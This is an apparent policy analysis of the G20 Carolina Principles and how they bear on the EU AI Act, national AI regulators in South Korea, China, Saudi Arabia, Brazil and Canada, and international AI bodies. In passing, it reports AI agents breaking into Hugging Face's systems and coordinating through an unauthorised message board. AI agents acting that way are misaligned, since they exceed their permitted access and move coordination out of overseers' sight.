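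Most recipients had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the safety questions covered how developers stop people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission did not write to every developer, she said, because it had been in close contact with some of them for months.

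Virkkunen also attended the G20 meeting, where Elon Musk complained that in the EU new things are "generally default illegal". That describes the rules on AI models poorly. Developers can release a model without permission, but they have to meet the AI Act's requirements, and the Commission can take action against them if they do not.

Axios' *EU tech chief* reports that Virkkunen saw less difference between the United States and the EU than her hosts did. She said the two often end up with "very similar things anyway", although American safeguards tend to come through state laws and court cases. She added that the EU was working on a framework for testing models before release and giving trusted partners access to them, and was also discussing this with the G7 group of large democracies.

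Her argument is convincing on the risks that worry governments. In 2026 the EU and the United States both wanted to know whether a new model could help hackers and whether its developer could control it. But their methods differ a good deal. The EU has published its rules and fines, and a company can challenge a decision in court. The American reviews follow no published framework, yet the June export controls on Anthropic were a stronger intervention than any the AI Office has made.

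Virkkunen did not publicly criticise the Carolina Principles. After the meeting she said that the EU was eager to encourage innovation, but that governments should also prepare together for risks such as the summer's attacks by AI agents. She added that it was "not easy to agree among so many different countries", The Star reported. This suggests that she saw the text as a compromise rather than a decision to follow the American approach.

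The Commission's tone hardened soon afterwards. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). In October, when Virkkunen disclosed the requests about the summer's break-ins, she said that AI must remain under human "direction, oversight and control", according to *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which draws on a Euronews report. Endorsing the Principles evidently did not make the Commission more reluctant to use its new powers.

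### Does the AI Act fit clauses III.1 and III.2?

Clause III.1 of the Carolina Principles gives preference to existing sector frameworks "where appropriate". An EU official could defend the AI Act under this clause by pointing first to products. A company that makes AI diagnostic tools will usually answer to the medical device regulator it already knows, and a bank to its financial supervisor. For machinery, legislators chose what they called "a sectoral approach". No sector framework exists for general-purpose models, so the AI Office does not displace one.

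III.2 says that new rules should fill gaps in existing law. The official could respond by quoting the Omnibus, in which legislators wrote that the high-risk requirements deal with problems specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, and add to product law "without duplicating" it.

The EU's new ban on "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, is a good example. Making or sharing such an image may already be a crime, but criminal law may not cover the company that supplied the tool. Since 2 December, the ban has prohibited companies from selling an AI system in the EU if its purpose is to make these images. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lack adequate safeguards. The same rules apply to child sexual abuse material.

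A critic would answer that the Act starts from the technology and fits the sectors in afterwards, while III.1 recommends the reverse. The maker of the diagnostic tool may have one regulator but must still meet two sets of requirements. The Act also lists hiring and lending as high-risk uses, where equality, employment, consumer and data protection law already apply.

The Omnibus also offers some support for the critic's case. Legislators acknowledged that applying both the AI Act and the machinery law "might lead to overlaps". They also found that delays in preparing standards and national authorities had made the Act's burden "heavier than expected". The Commission's power to switch off duplicated requirements suggests that some duplication exists.

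The EU official can reply that III.2 is about "any new regulation", and that the AI Act was already two years old when ministers endorsed the Principles, so the clause applies more to future EU legislation. The official can also point out that the Omnibus is an attempt to remove duplication, and that in III.5 ministers encourage governments to correct rules that have proved badly calibrated. Even if both replies are right, some overlaps remain.

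The rules on general-purpose models fit both clauses well because they fill a gap and do not displace any sector regulator. The rules for regulated products fit III.1, but they will not fit III.2 properly until the Commission has removed the overlaps.

The Act's list of high-risk uses is the hardest part to defend. A government following the Principles closely would first have tried to improve employment or credit law, and written new AI rules only for what those laws could not cover. But the case against the Act is incomplete, because the loan example shows that existing law can leave the supplier of a harmful tool almost untouched. III.2 allows new rules for that kind of gap, though it gives less support to rules that repeat duties employers and banks already have.

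### What could change the Act?

The Principles are non-binding and cannot change the Act, which is an EU regulation and therefore law in all 27 member states. EU legislators can amend the Act and the Court of Justice can interpret it, but a statement by G20 ministers has no role in either process. Germany could not cite the Principles to justify leaving its market surveillance authority without powers, and the Commission could take it to court if it tried.

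The Principles are more likely to matter when the Commission makes decisions that legislators have left to it. It has to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on avoiding duplicate work for companies, write the AI requirements for machinery and decide which product rules to stop applying. An industry lobbyist could quote III.2 on each of these, but would gain little from the G20 text because the Omnibus, which is binding, already requires the Commission to avoid duplication.

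American trade pressure could have more effect because it can impose economic costs, and the United States already uses tariffs against the EU's digital rules. In July the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law for large platforms. Soares reports that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

A fine under the AI Act could be much larger. For a company with annual sales of €350 billion, roughly those of Google's parent, Alphabet, the 3% maximum would be €10.5 billion. The Commission would be unlikely to impose the maximum for a first breach. But the leading developers are mostly American, so almost any large fine would risk a trade dispute.

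Threats do not seem to have stopped the EU from enforcing its laws so far. The Star's *EU queries Apple, Google, Microsoft over financial scams* (2025) described a similar confrontation over the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Trump had threatened retaliation, but the EU promised not to back down and the Commission kept questioning American companies. In 2026 the Commission fined Google and began enforcing the AI Act despite the tariffs.

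The delay to the high-risk duties is harder to interpret. American officials and companies had many reasons to welcome it, and their pressure may have made it easier to agree on. But the standards and many of the national authorities were late. The same law also gave the AI Office more power over American chatbots and added the two bans, which are hard to explain as concessions to Washington.

If pressure works, it will probably affect enforcement before it changes the law. Amending the Act took about eight months even when the institutions broadly agreed, whereas the AI Office can decide fairly quickly to keep a case informal, accept a company's promises or set a small fine. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". That period runs until early February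 2027.

Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the AI Office has become more lenient. It must publish its decisions to fine a company over an AI system or to accept binding commitments, but if it never opens a case, there is no such decision to publish.

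## What does it mean for other members that have or plan AI authorities?

South Korea, China, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Canada can keep the bodies they have, and go ahead with the ones they plan, without breaking anything they might have agreed to in Chapel Hill. But the Carolina Principles are more awkward for a planned body than for one that already exists. In clause III.3, G20 ministers recommend relying on "existing legal frameworks where possible", without setting a date by which those frameworks must have existed. A country that already has an AI law can therefore count it as existing law, while a country still debating one has to explain why its current laws are not enough.

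### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, a general law on AI, came into force on 22 January 2026. The National Assembly left enforcement to the Ministry of Science and ICT and did not create a new regulator. Two specialised bodies work alongside the ministry, but neither can impose fines. The National AI Strategy Committee, which the president chairs, coordinates policy across the government. The AI Safety Institute, which opened in 2024 inside a state electronics research institute, tests models and studies their risks.

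The Act regulates *high-impact* AI most strictly, meaning systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights in listed fields such as medical care, hiring and lending. Companies that supply these systems must manage the risks and arrange human oversight. They must also tell users when a product relies on high-impact or generative AI, and label AI-generated content. Developers of the largest models have extra safety duties. As in the EU, the supplier of the loan-scoring tool would therefore have its own legal duties.

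The ministry can inspect a company's records and order it to stop or correct a breach. The maximum fine, even for ignoring an order, is 30 million won (about US$20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. The EU, by comparison, can fine a large company many millions of euros.

So far the main complaint has been that companies can't tell what the law requires. By late September the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries, 212 of them (46%) about the duty to inform users and label content, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times. The ministry had already published detailed guidelines. The number of queries is weak evidence that the law is failing, because it may also mean that companies are taking the law seriously.

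A Korean lawyer, Kang Ji-won, made a more worrying criticism in November, according to 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*. She said the Act leaves it unclear who has which duties, and there are too few procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident. A new agency would face the same problem, because the law itself is unclear.

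Legislators are already trying to amend it. They introduced nine amending bills between 22 June and 3 August, as 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, reported. Some would loosen the Act. One, for instance, would drop the labelling duty where somebody has used AI only for minor editing such as colour correction. Others would extend it:

- A bill from the opposition People Power Party would let the state designate and manage models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety.
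- A bill from the governing Democratic Party would make companies set the limits of an AI agent's authority in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. Its sponsors introduced it three weeks before Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents had broken into its systems.
- A bill from the small Progressive Party would treat AI that assigns or manages workers as high-impact.

The first of these would change oversight the most, because the Act mostly regulates AI by its use, while the bill would give the state a direct role in supervising dangerous models. It still would not require a separate agency.

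The most important change since Chapel Hill came on 6 November, when the National AI Strategy Committee adopted a framework for future AI legislation. Ministries are to amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before proposing new ones, according to 김's *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (2026). Defence and national security, which the Act does not cover, will get separate legislation. The framework is meant to prevent AI laws from overlapping and contradicting one another, according to 서울신문's *AI 입법 중복 막는다…정부, 기본법 중심 정비* (2026).

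This closely resembles the advice on duplication in clause III.2, though nothing public suggests that the committee took the idea from the G20. Korean ministries had a practical reason to want it, since several now write rules on AI. In November, for example, the interior ministry issued rules under a separate law on public-sector AI, covering how public bodies must list and publish the AI services they use (강, 2026, *행안부, 공공 AI법 이행 속도…AI 서비스 관리·공개기준 마련*).

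The Korean framework also shows that the meaning of "existing law first" depends on what a country counts as existing law. In the United States, the principle is an argument against a general AI statute, but South Korea already has such a statute, so applying the principle there means amending it.

The Principles would give an opponent of the Korean arrangement little support. The ministry is an existing body, and the Act is existing law under III.3, though not the kind of sector-specific framework ministers prefer in III.1. The Principles would be more useful for opposing particular amendments. For example, an employers' group could argue under III.2 that labour law already protects workers from unfair management decisions, whether or not a manager uses AI. No Korean politician or business group is known to have quoted the Principles in this way.

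### China

China regulates AI through existing government bodies rather than a separate AI authority. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which already regulated online content and personal data, leads. Ministries including those for industry, science and public security act within their own fields. In 2023 the CAC and six other government bodies jointly issued rules for generative AI services, based on China's existing laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

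A company that wants to offer the Chinese public a chatbot capable of influencing public opinion must first complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the CAC. The CAC can order it to correct problems or suspend the service. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. The rules apply mainly to services for the public, so a company that develops a model only for its own use largely avoids them.

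China relies on existing regulators but still checks chatbots before release, the kind of government approval that David Sacks warned against in the United States. Elon Musk's phrase for the EU, "default illegal", fits China's chatbot rules better than it fits the EU. A country that prefers existing regulators can still choose how strict they are.

In *美國白宮科技政策辦公室（OSTP）與商務部主導提出的《新興技術卡羅萊納原則》*, a commentary published in Taiwan, 陳 (2026) argues that signing the Principles suited Beijing because their opposition to new AI regulators matched China's reliance on the CAC. 陳 also argues that signing helped China avoid diplomatic isolation and left the EU looking more isolated.

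The first part of this explanation is mistaken, because the text contains no such opposition. The CAC is also not the kind of regulator that ministers praise in III.1, since it works across sectors and writes rules specifically for AI. The preamble's passage on national sovereignty probably suited China better, because China can endorse it and keep censoring chatbots.

China endorsed the Carolina Principles, but on 11 September the state-run newspaper Global Times published a commentary criticizing them, *“卡罗来纳原则”藏着美国利己盘算* (2026) (roughly, "The Carolina Principles conceal America's self-interested calculations"). In it, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai argues that American policy has the single purpose of helping large technology companies. On this view, light regulation lowers their costs at home, and promoting similar rules abroad opens markets for them because governments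 that adopt those rules are easier to sell to.

The Fudan scholar connects the Principles to an American executive order that promotes exports of the "AI technology stack", a package of American chips, cloud services, models and applications. The order is also meant to spread American standards and ways of governing AI worldwide. In the scholar's reading, the Principles add rules to the package.

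The commentary explains the choice of forum in a similar way. The G7 includes only American allies, whereas the G20 also includes China, India and Brazil, so Washington could use the G20 to see how large emerging economies respond to its ideas. According to the commentary, the administration also had a domestic motive, as it wanted to reassure investors before the November midterm elections while several states were protesting against data centres.

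Two of the commentary's arguments deserve more attention than its accusation of self-interest, which could apply to most countries' trade policy. The first is that the United States wants fewer regulatory barriers to selling AI across borders but restricts exports of advanced chips to China. The commentary calls this spreading technology to partners while limiting competitors. The contradiction is real, though American officials would answer that export controls concern national security, while the Principles concern regulation.

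The other argument is that light regulation may help developing countries adopt AI quickly at first, but they could later depend on suppliers they cannot control. Using a foreign company's models does not give a country the computing power, skilled workers and industry to build its own. The warning also applies to Chinese suppliers, which the commentary does not mention. In III.9, ministers mention "supporting domestic technological capabilities" only as one of the aims of voluntary cooperation.

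The commentary repeats the common misreading that the Principles generally avoid new AI regulators, but it objects to who would gain from common rules and who would write them. It does not defend new regulators or complain about relying on existing ones, which would have been odd for a Chinese newspaper given the CAC's role. Because it is one scholar's argument in a state newspaper, it shows what Beijing is willing to publish but isn't an official policy statement.

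With no plan for a separate domestic regulator, China gives opponents of new AI agencies nothing to quote the Principles against.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia created a national body for AI earlier than most G20 members. The king established the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) by royal order in 2019, and it reports to the prime minister, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. It sets national policy on data and AI, runs much of the government's data infrastructure and promotes AI in public services.

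SDAIA's strongest regulatory powers come from the Personal Data Protection Law, which took effect in September 2023. After a one-year transition, SDAIA could fully enforce the law, with fines of up to 5 million riyals (about US$1.3 million) for most breaches. SDAIA's AI ethics principles and generative AI guidelines are advisory. It can therefore punish a company for mishandling the personal data used to train a model, but has much weaker powers over a model that is dangerous for other reasons.

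Sector regulators have kept their existing responsibilities. The Saudi Food and Drug Authority, for instance, reviews medical devices that contain AI. This division of work is consistent with clause III.1, even though SDAIA is a separate AI authority.

The Principles would matter more if the Saudi government gave SDAIA binding powers over AI in every sector. A hospital company might then object under III.2 that the new rules duplicated medical device law. The company would have few public forums for this objection, because the national consultative assembly is appointed and the king can give SDAIA new duties by decree.

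SDAIA also has a conflict of interest because it both promotes and oversees AI. Officials who are judged on how quickly ministries adopt AI may also have to decide whether a system is ready. South Korea's science ministry has a similar conflict. Assigning oversight to an existing body or a new one removes the conflict only if the law separates the two roles.

### Brazil

Brazil is considering a middle option between relying on existing regulators and creating a new agency. The Senate passed an AI bill, PL 2338/2023, in December 2024. It would create a national system for regulating AI, coordinated by the data protection authority, the ANPD. Existing regulators would keep responsibility for AI in their own fields, such as the central bank for banking and the health regulator for medical devices. The ANPD would write general rules and directly supervise fields that have no regulator.

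The Senate's version would require developers and users of high-risk systems to assess and reduce risks, and would ban some uses of AI. Regulators could fine a company up to 50 million reais for each violation, or suspend its system. Until Congress passes the bill, the ANPD can act on AI only under the data protection law, much like Britain's data protection regulator.

The Chamber of Deputies has been slow to take up the bill. In June its president, Hugo Motta, said that the text was still being prepared and that progress depended on talks with the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). His caution makes sense because any changes the Chamber makes must go back to the Senate. In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the October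 elections.

*Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026), from the Senate's news service, Senado Notícias, reported that the Chamber was still discussing the bill on 1 October, a month after Chapel Hill, along with 37 proposals attached to it. Another pending bill would set rules for AI in the public sector. The article contrasted Brazil's debate with a late-September meeting at which Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set aside the idea of regulating AI.

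Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, an existing body, has filled part of the gap by imposing its own requirements on AI in the 2026 campaign, which Startupi described as immediate and severe. Election law made the court responsible for campaigns, whatever technology candidates used, so it did not have to wait for Congress. This is a good but narrow example of what ministers recommend in III.1, because an electoral court can order a platform to remove a fake video of a candidate but has no authority over an algorithm that rejects loan applicants.

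Both sides of the Brazilian debate could cite the Principles. A supporter would point out that sector regulators keep their fields, as III.1 recommends, and that the ANPD's direct role covers fields where nobody else is responsible, which is a gap in the sense of III.2. An opponent would focus on the general duties for high-risk AI. A bank that scores borrowers must already follow the central bank's rules, consumer law and data protection law, so the opponent could say that a fourth set of requirements duplicates existing protections.

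The opponent's objection to the duties is fair, but the objection to the institution is weak because Brazil would be expanding the remit of an existing body, the ANPD. Even a government that wanted to avoid new regulators could accept most of the design. If Congress decided that the high-risk duties went too far, it could cut them and keep the ANPD as coordinator.

No Brazilian legislator or company is known to have quoted the Principles against the bill. The United States also had a stronger way to apply pressure. In July 2025, long before the Chapel Hill meeting, it opened a trade investigation into Brazil that covered the country's digital policies. Such an investigation can lead to tariffs, which would matter far more to exporters than a clause in a non-binding text.

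### Canada

Canada was closer to having a dedicated AI regulator four years ago than it is now. Bill C-27, introduced in 2022, contained an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act that would have set rules for high-impact systems and provided for an AI and Data Commissioner, an official in the industry department who would help the minister enforce them. The bill died in January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session, as AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-36* recounts.

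The government has not revived that part of the bill. *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada's Federal Private Sector Privacy Law*, a guide by the law firm WeirFoulds, notes that the privacy bill that replaced C-27 in June 2026 contains no equivalent AI legislation. The new bill does require organisations to explain automated decisions that seriously affect a person, such as the refusal of a loan.

The chapter on protecting the public in *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026) does not propose an AI regulator either. It instead promises C$50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which studies risks and evaluates models, along with a certification programme to help people recognise trustworthy products.

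But Canada does plan a powerful new digital regulator, and part of its job would be to oversee AI chatbots.

#### The Digital Safety Commission

The Canadian government introduced the Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, in June 2026. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission to oversee large social media services and chatbots. According to its *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, a chatbot company would have to reduce the risk that its product poses as a human or a licensed professional, manipulates users to keep them engaged, or encourages self-harm. If a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to hurt somebody, the service would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the person to human help.

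The commission could inspect companies, investigate complaints and issue binding orders. It would also write guidelines on when a company should tell the police about a user who may be about to kill or seriously harm someone. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* puts the maximum administrative penalty at C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For offences, the limits rise to C$20 million or 5%.

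Two weeks after Chapel Hill, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told a conference in Montreal that the country was setting up "a regulator with teeth" that could impose "billions of dollars in fines". *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”* (2026), from the technology news site BetaKit, reported his remarks. A penalty of 3% of yearly revenue would reach C$1 billion only for a company with revenue above C$33 billion, so he must have been thinking of the very largest companies. His remarks suggest that he did not feel bound by an American campaign against new regulators.

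Under the definition used here, the commission would be a new digital regulator with some responsibility for AI rather than an AI authority, because the government did not design it specifically for AI. It would have power over chatbots because the public uses them, so it would have little to do with how a laboratory tests an unreleased model. An accident like the Hugging Face break-in would probably fall outside its remit.

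#### A merger with privacy enforcement

A second bill, C-36, would give the commission a much broader role by putting it in charge of overseeing companies' use of personal data, which the Privacy Commissioner has done for more than two decades. The Privacy Commissioner would then oversee only federal institutions.

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, strongly opposes this in *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator* (2026). He points out that the Privacy Commissioner reports directly to Parliament, while the cabinet would appoint all five members of the commission. The same five people would regulate online content and the personal data held by every bank, airline and shop. He knows of no comparable democracy that combines the two jobs. Britain and Australia, for example, have separate regulators for privacy and online safety.

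The case for merging them is that real problems usually cross the division between them. McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada's New Privacy Regulator*, from another law firm, gives the example of a social network that must check children's ages, recommends content automatically and sells targeted advertising. This raises questions of privacy, safety and consumer protection at once, and a single regulator would give the company one answer. The current privacy regulator also cannot issue the orders and penalties that the commission could, although Parliament could give it those powers without a merger.

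Geist's argument is close to the reasoning about expertise in clause III.1. An opponent of C-36 could fairly say that the government would be moving privacy work from an experienced regulator to one that does not yet exist. The Principles support this objection better than they support one to the commission's work on chatbots, where no regulator has comparable duties to enforce and the government can point to a gap under III.2.

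#### Building the regulator before the rules

Bill C-34 falls well short of the clear and predictable route to compliance that ministers want in clause III.3. Geist (2026), in *Regulator First, Rules Later*, counts roughly 50 important decisions that the bill leaves to the cabinet and the future commission. MPs asked Marc Miller, the minister responsible, how a platform could win an exemption from the bill's ban on accounts for under-16s. He answered that the regulator would write the guidelines.

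The order of events could make this worse. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), the ban would apply first, and services could become exempt only after the commission approved their safety plans. But the commission might not be running when the ban begins. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, advised MPs to delay the ban until the commission can review the plans. In October, Miller had no timeline for the new regulator, according to Global News' *Miller says government moving quickly but no timeline for new digital regulator*.

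A service that was safe for teenagers might therefore have to exclude them for months because nobody was in the office to approve its plan. Ministers want governments to weigh this kind of delay under III.6. Laidlaw's amendment would remove most of the problem while keeping the commission.

Even so, the bill is moving fairly quickly. The House of Commons debated it in October, and its heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November (Geist, 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). MediaPolicy.ca reported that by 5 December the committee had one day of testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. The governing Liberals have a majority, so they can decide which amendments pass.

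#### What Canada wanted in Chapel Hill

A government spokesperson told Rozen that Canada's delegation went to Chapel Hill to argue for "public trust and safety" alongside innovation. In the preamble to the Principles, ministers list building "public trust" among governments' shared aims, and they use "trustworthy" several times. The word "safety" does not appear in the document, where ministers refer instead to risk, security and protections.

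Canada may not be responsible for the references to trust, since other delegations may have wanted them too. Either way, Canada did not need stronger wording to proceed with its domestic plans.

### Where opponents could use the Principles

The table compares the five members. "AI role inside an existing body" includes cases where a legislature gives an established ministry or regulator new AI duties, whether or not it sets up a separate office there.

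| Member | Arrangement | Main body | Most useful argument for an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI role inside an existing body | Ministry of Science and ICT | Some proposed amendments may duplicate existing law (III.2) |
| China | Existing regulators only | Cyberspace Administration of China | None against a new body, because it plans none |
| Saudi Arabia | Separate AI authority | SDAIA | Binding rules for every sector could duplicate sector law (III.2), if SDAIA gained that power |
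| Brazil | AI role inside an existing body, if the bill passes | ANPD | High-risk duties may repeat banking, consumer and data protection law (III.2) |
| Canada | Existing regulators only for now, with a new digital regulator planned | Digital Safety Commission, if Parliament creates it | Moving privacy work would waste existing expertise (III.1), and the rules are unclear (III.3) |

Having a separate AI agency or a comprehensive AI law does not necessarily mean stricter oversight. China can keep a chatbot off the market using existing regulators, while Saudi Arabia's dedicated authority has issued mostly advice on AI. South Korea has a comprehensive law with tiny fines, and Canada plans very large fines without a comprehensive AI law.

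Canada's plan is the most open to criticism under the Principles because it creates a new organisation and takes work away from an existing one, but no Canadian opponent is known to have used them. Collins (2026) reported in *MPs eager to move forward on C-34* that the Conservative MP Rachael Thomas said in October there were "big questions" about the scope of the commission's authority. She could have cited III.2 in support. In committee, Conservatives concentrated on how the bill defines hate speech.

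Opponents have good reasons not to cite the G20 in their arguments. Canadian critics can appeal to the constitutional right to free expression, which a court can enforce. The Principles are also little known, and quoting an American proposal would be politically awkward while Canada is in a trade war with the United States. Brazilian opponents may feel the same way. Companies might still quote the Principles in private meetings with officials, leaving no public record.

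If the commission is created, the Principles may be easier to use there than in Parliament. McCarthy Tétrault notes that under C-36 the commission would have to consider innovation, economic growth and Canada's international trade obligations, among other factors. The Principles are not binding, so they could not count as trade obligations. But a company facing a large penalty could quote them as evidence of what G20 governments, including Canada's, consider good for innovation, though the commission would be free to give that evidence very little weight.

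American trade pressure is more likely to change Canadian policy. In June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's tax on large digital companies and threatened Canadian exports. Within days, the Canadian government announced that it would repeal the tax, which it had defended for years.

Canada's committee will consider amendments to C-34 in the new year, and Brazil's Chamber has yet to vote on its AI bill. If the G20 leaders in Doral ask governments not to create new AI regulators, opponents in Canada would have a much clearer sentence to quote while MPs are still amending the bill. Such a request would help opponents less in Brazil, where the body proposed as coordinator already exists.

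## What does it mean for international AI bodies?

The Carolina Principles leave every G20 member free to join, fund or help create an international AI body. But ministers did not endorse any such body, and they were less enthusiastic about global cooperation on AI than the G20's previous chair.

In the preamble, ministers ask members to "preserve national sovereignty" over emerging technologies, "while allowing for engagement in international discussions". Sovereignty is a poor argument against a body that a government wants to join, because sovereign states are free to sign treaties. But the clause promises little beyond discussion, which can go on for years without agreement. Ministers did not mention shared rules, inspections or institutions.

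In clause III.9, ministers promote "voluntary international cooperation" to support the development and adoption of technology, but do not mention oversight. A government could perhaps describe an exchange of accident reports as "best practice knowledge sharing", another phrase in the clause, but that would stretch the wording. In the ministerial statement, the ministers encourage cooperation "in using AI". They are firmer about supply chains, writing that weaknesses "should be addressed through international collaboration".

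The only international rule-making that ministers clearly support is technical. In III.4 they favour standards from organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization. Companies follow these standards voluntarily unless a government writes them into law.

A year earlier, South Africa had chaired a G20 meeting on AI in Cape Town. In the G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025), the chair welcomed two UN resolutions on AI and stressed "multilateral cooperation and global AI governance". The chair also affirmed that each jurisdiction may regulate AI for itself, so the ministers in Chapel Hill did not introduce the idea of sovereignty. But they left out the UN and the phrase "global AI governance". Comparing the two texts exaggerates the shift in members' views, because a chair's statement does not need everyone's agreement.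 Still, the omission suited Washington. The Next Web had predicted that a G20 text that omitted AI governance would be a win for those who think nothing needs governing.

### What the United States opposes

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned against paralysing AI with regulation, and the United States declined to sign the summit's statement. That September, Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

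Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, called this a misrepresentation. He said the UN only offered platforms for cooperation and regulation "stays where regulation can be done in sovereign jurisdictions" (NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*). Gill was right about the UN's existing AI bodies, neither of which can make rules.

Five months later in New Delhi, Kratsios (2026) explained his objections more fully in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He argued that AI governance has to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. He thought a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and isolates developing countries from the AI economy. He also told governments not to join efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

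Many international bodies are neither useless nor dangerous, although this argument makes them look like one or the other. They issue recommendations that governments adopt when they find them useful, and the United States belongs to several of these bodies.

Kratsios also defined sovereignty in commercial terms, as "owning and using best-in-class technology", and offered American chips, models and financing to countries that wanted it. In June, US under secretary of state Jacob Helberg argued similarly for "innovation sovereignty" and rejected a global framework for AI, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Other G20 members that endorsed "national sovereignty" in September may have meant something different by it.

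American officials continued to oppose international control of AI after Chapel Hill. On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). The next day, Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). His remark is probably the best guide to how Washington reads the clause on "international discussions". It suggests that governments may talk as long as the talks do not produce an institution with authority over them.

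In practice the United States is more selective than these speeches suggest. The Center on International Cooperation at New York University describes a narrow deal on AI incidents that the United States and China made around the time of the September debates. The United States also relies on international organisations for economic work. In the US Treasury's *G20 Chair's Statement* (2026), finance ministers asked the OECD, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund for policy advice on growth and declared support for the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators. They finished the statement on 1 September, the day before their colleagues endorsed the Carolina Principles.

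### The bodies and their powers

None of the main international bodies working on AI can inspect a developer or fine one. The table gives their main features.

| Body | Who takes part | Main work | Power over governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts, who serve as individuals | Assessing the evidence on AI | None |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, with companies and researchers | Discussing policy | None |
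| World AI Cooperation Organization | Open to all countries, under China's proposal | Sharing technology and coordinating rules | Not defined in the proposal |
| OECD | Mostly wealthy democracies, plus partners | Principles, definitions and data | None through its AI principles, which are non-binding |
| Network of AI institutes | National testing bodies | Comparing test methods | None |
| FSB | Financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, plus international bodies | Monitoring risk and making recommendations | Peer pressure |

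The UN General Assembly created the first two in August 2025 and limited both to non-military AI. The panel reviews research and is supposed to inform governments without telling them what to do. Even so, the United States opposed it. In February 2026, the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

The panel is already producing evidence that governments can use. In September it published an account of the Hugging Face break-in, including the unauthorised message board OpenAI's agents had used to coordinate. Governments with no AI institute therefore got the same description of the incident as those with large ones. However, the panel cannot make companies answer questions.

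Its findings go to the Global Dialogue, which held an opening session in September 2025. The Assembly scheduled the first full meetings for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Unlike the G7 and G20, the Dialogue gives every country a voice, but so many participants are unlikely to agree on anything detailed.

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. He said it would help developing countries obtain AI and coordinate rules. It would compete with the American export programme for those countries, so the American government has a commercial reason to dislike it as well as its general objection to global governance.

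The OECD does more practical work. It maintains the AI principles that the G20 borrowed in 2019, collects reports of AI incidents, mostly from the press, and runs a reporting system in which developers voluntarily describe how they manage risks. The incident reports and the developers' accounts both depend on what journalists or companies choose to publish. China, India and Brazil are not full members of the OECD, although it involves some non-members in its AI work.

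The network of institutes began in 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Governments now call it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name omits "safety" and closely matches the ministers' call in Chapel Hill to "advance measurement science for AI". The network is probably the international AI body most compatible with the Carolina Principles, because its members make no rules and cooperate voluntarily. It is also limited by what each institute can obtain at home, which in Britain and the United States is whatever developers agree to share.

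#### The Financial Stability Board

The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009 to watch for risks that could spread between countries through the financial system. It is not an AI body. Its members include central banks, finance ministries and regulators, and it has a small secretariat in Basel, Switzerland. It also consults about 70 other jurisdictions through regional groups (FSB, 2026).

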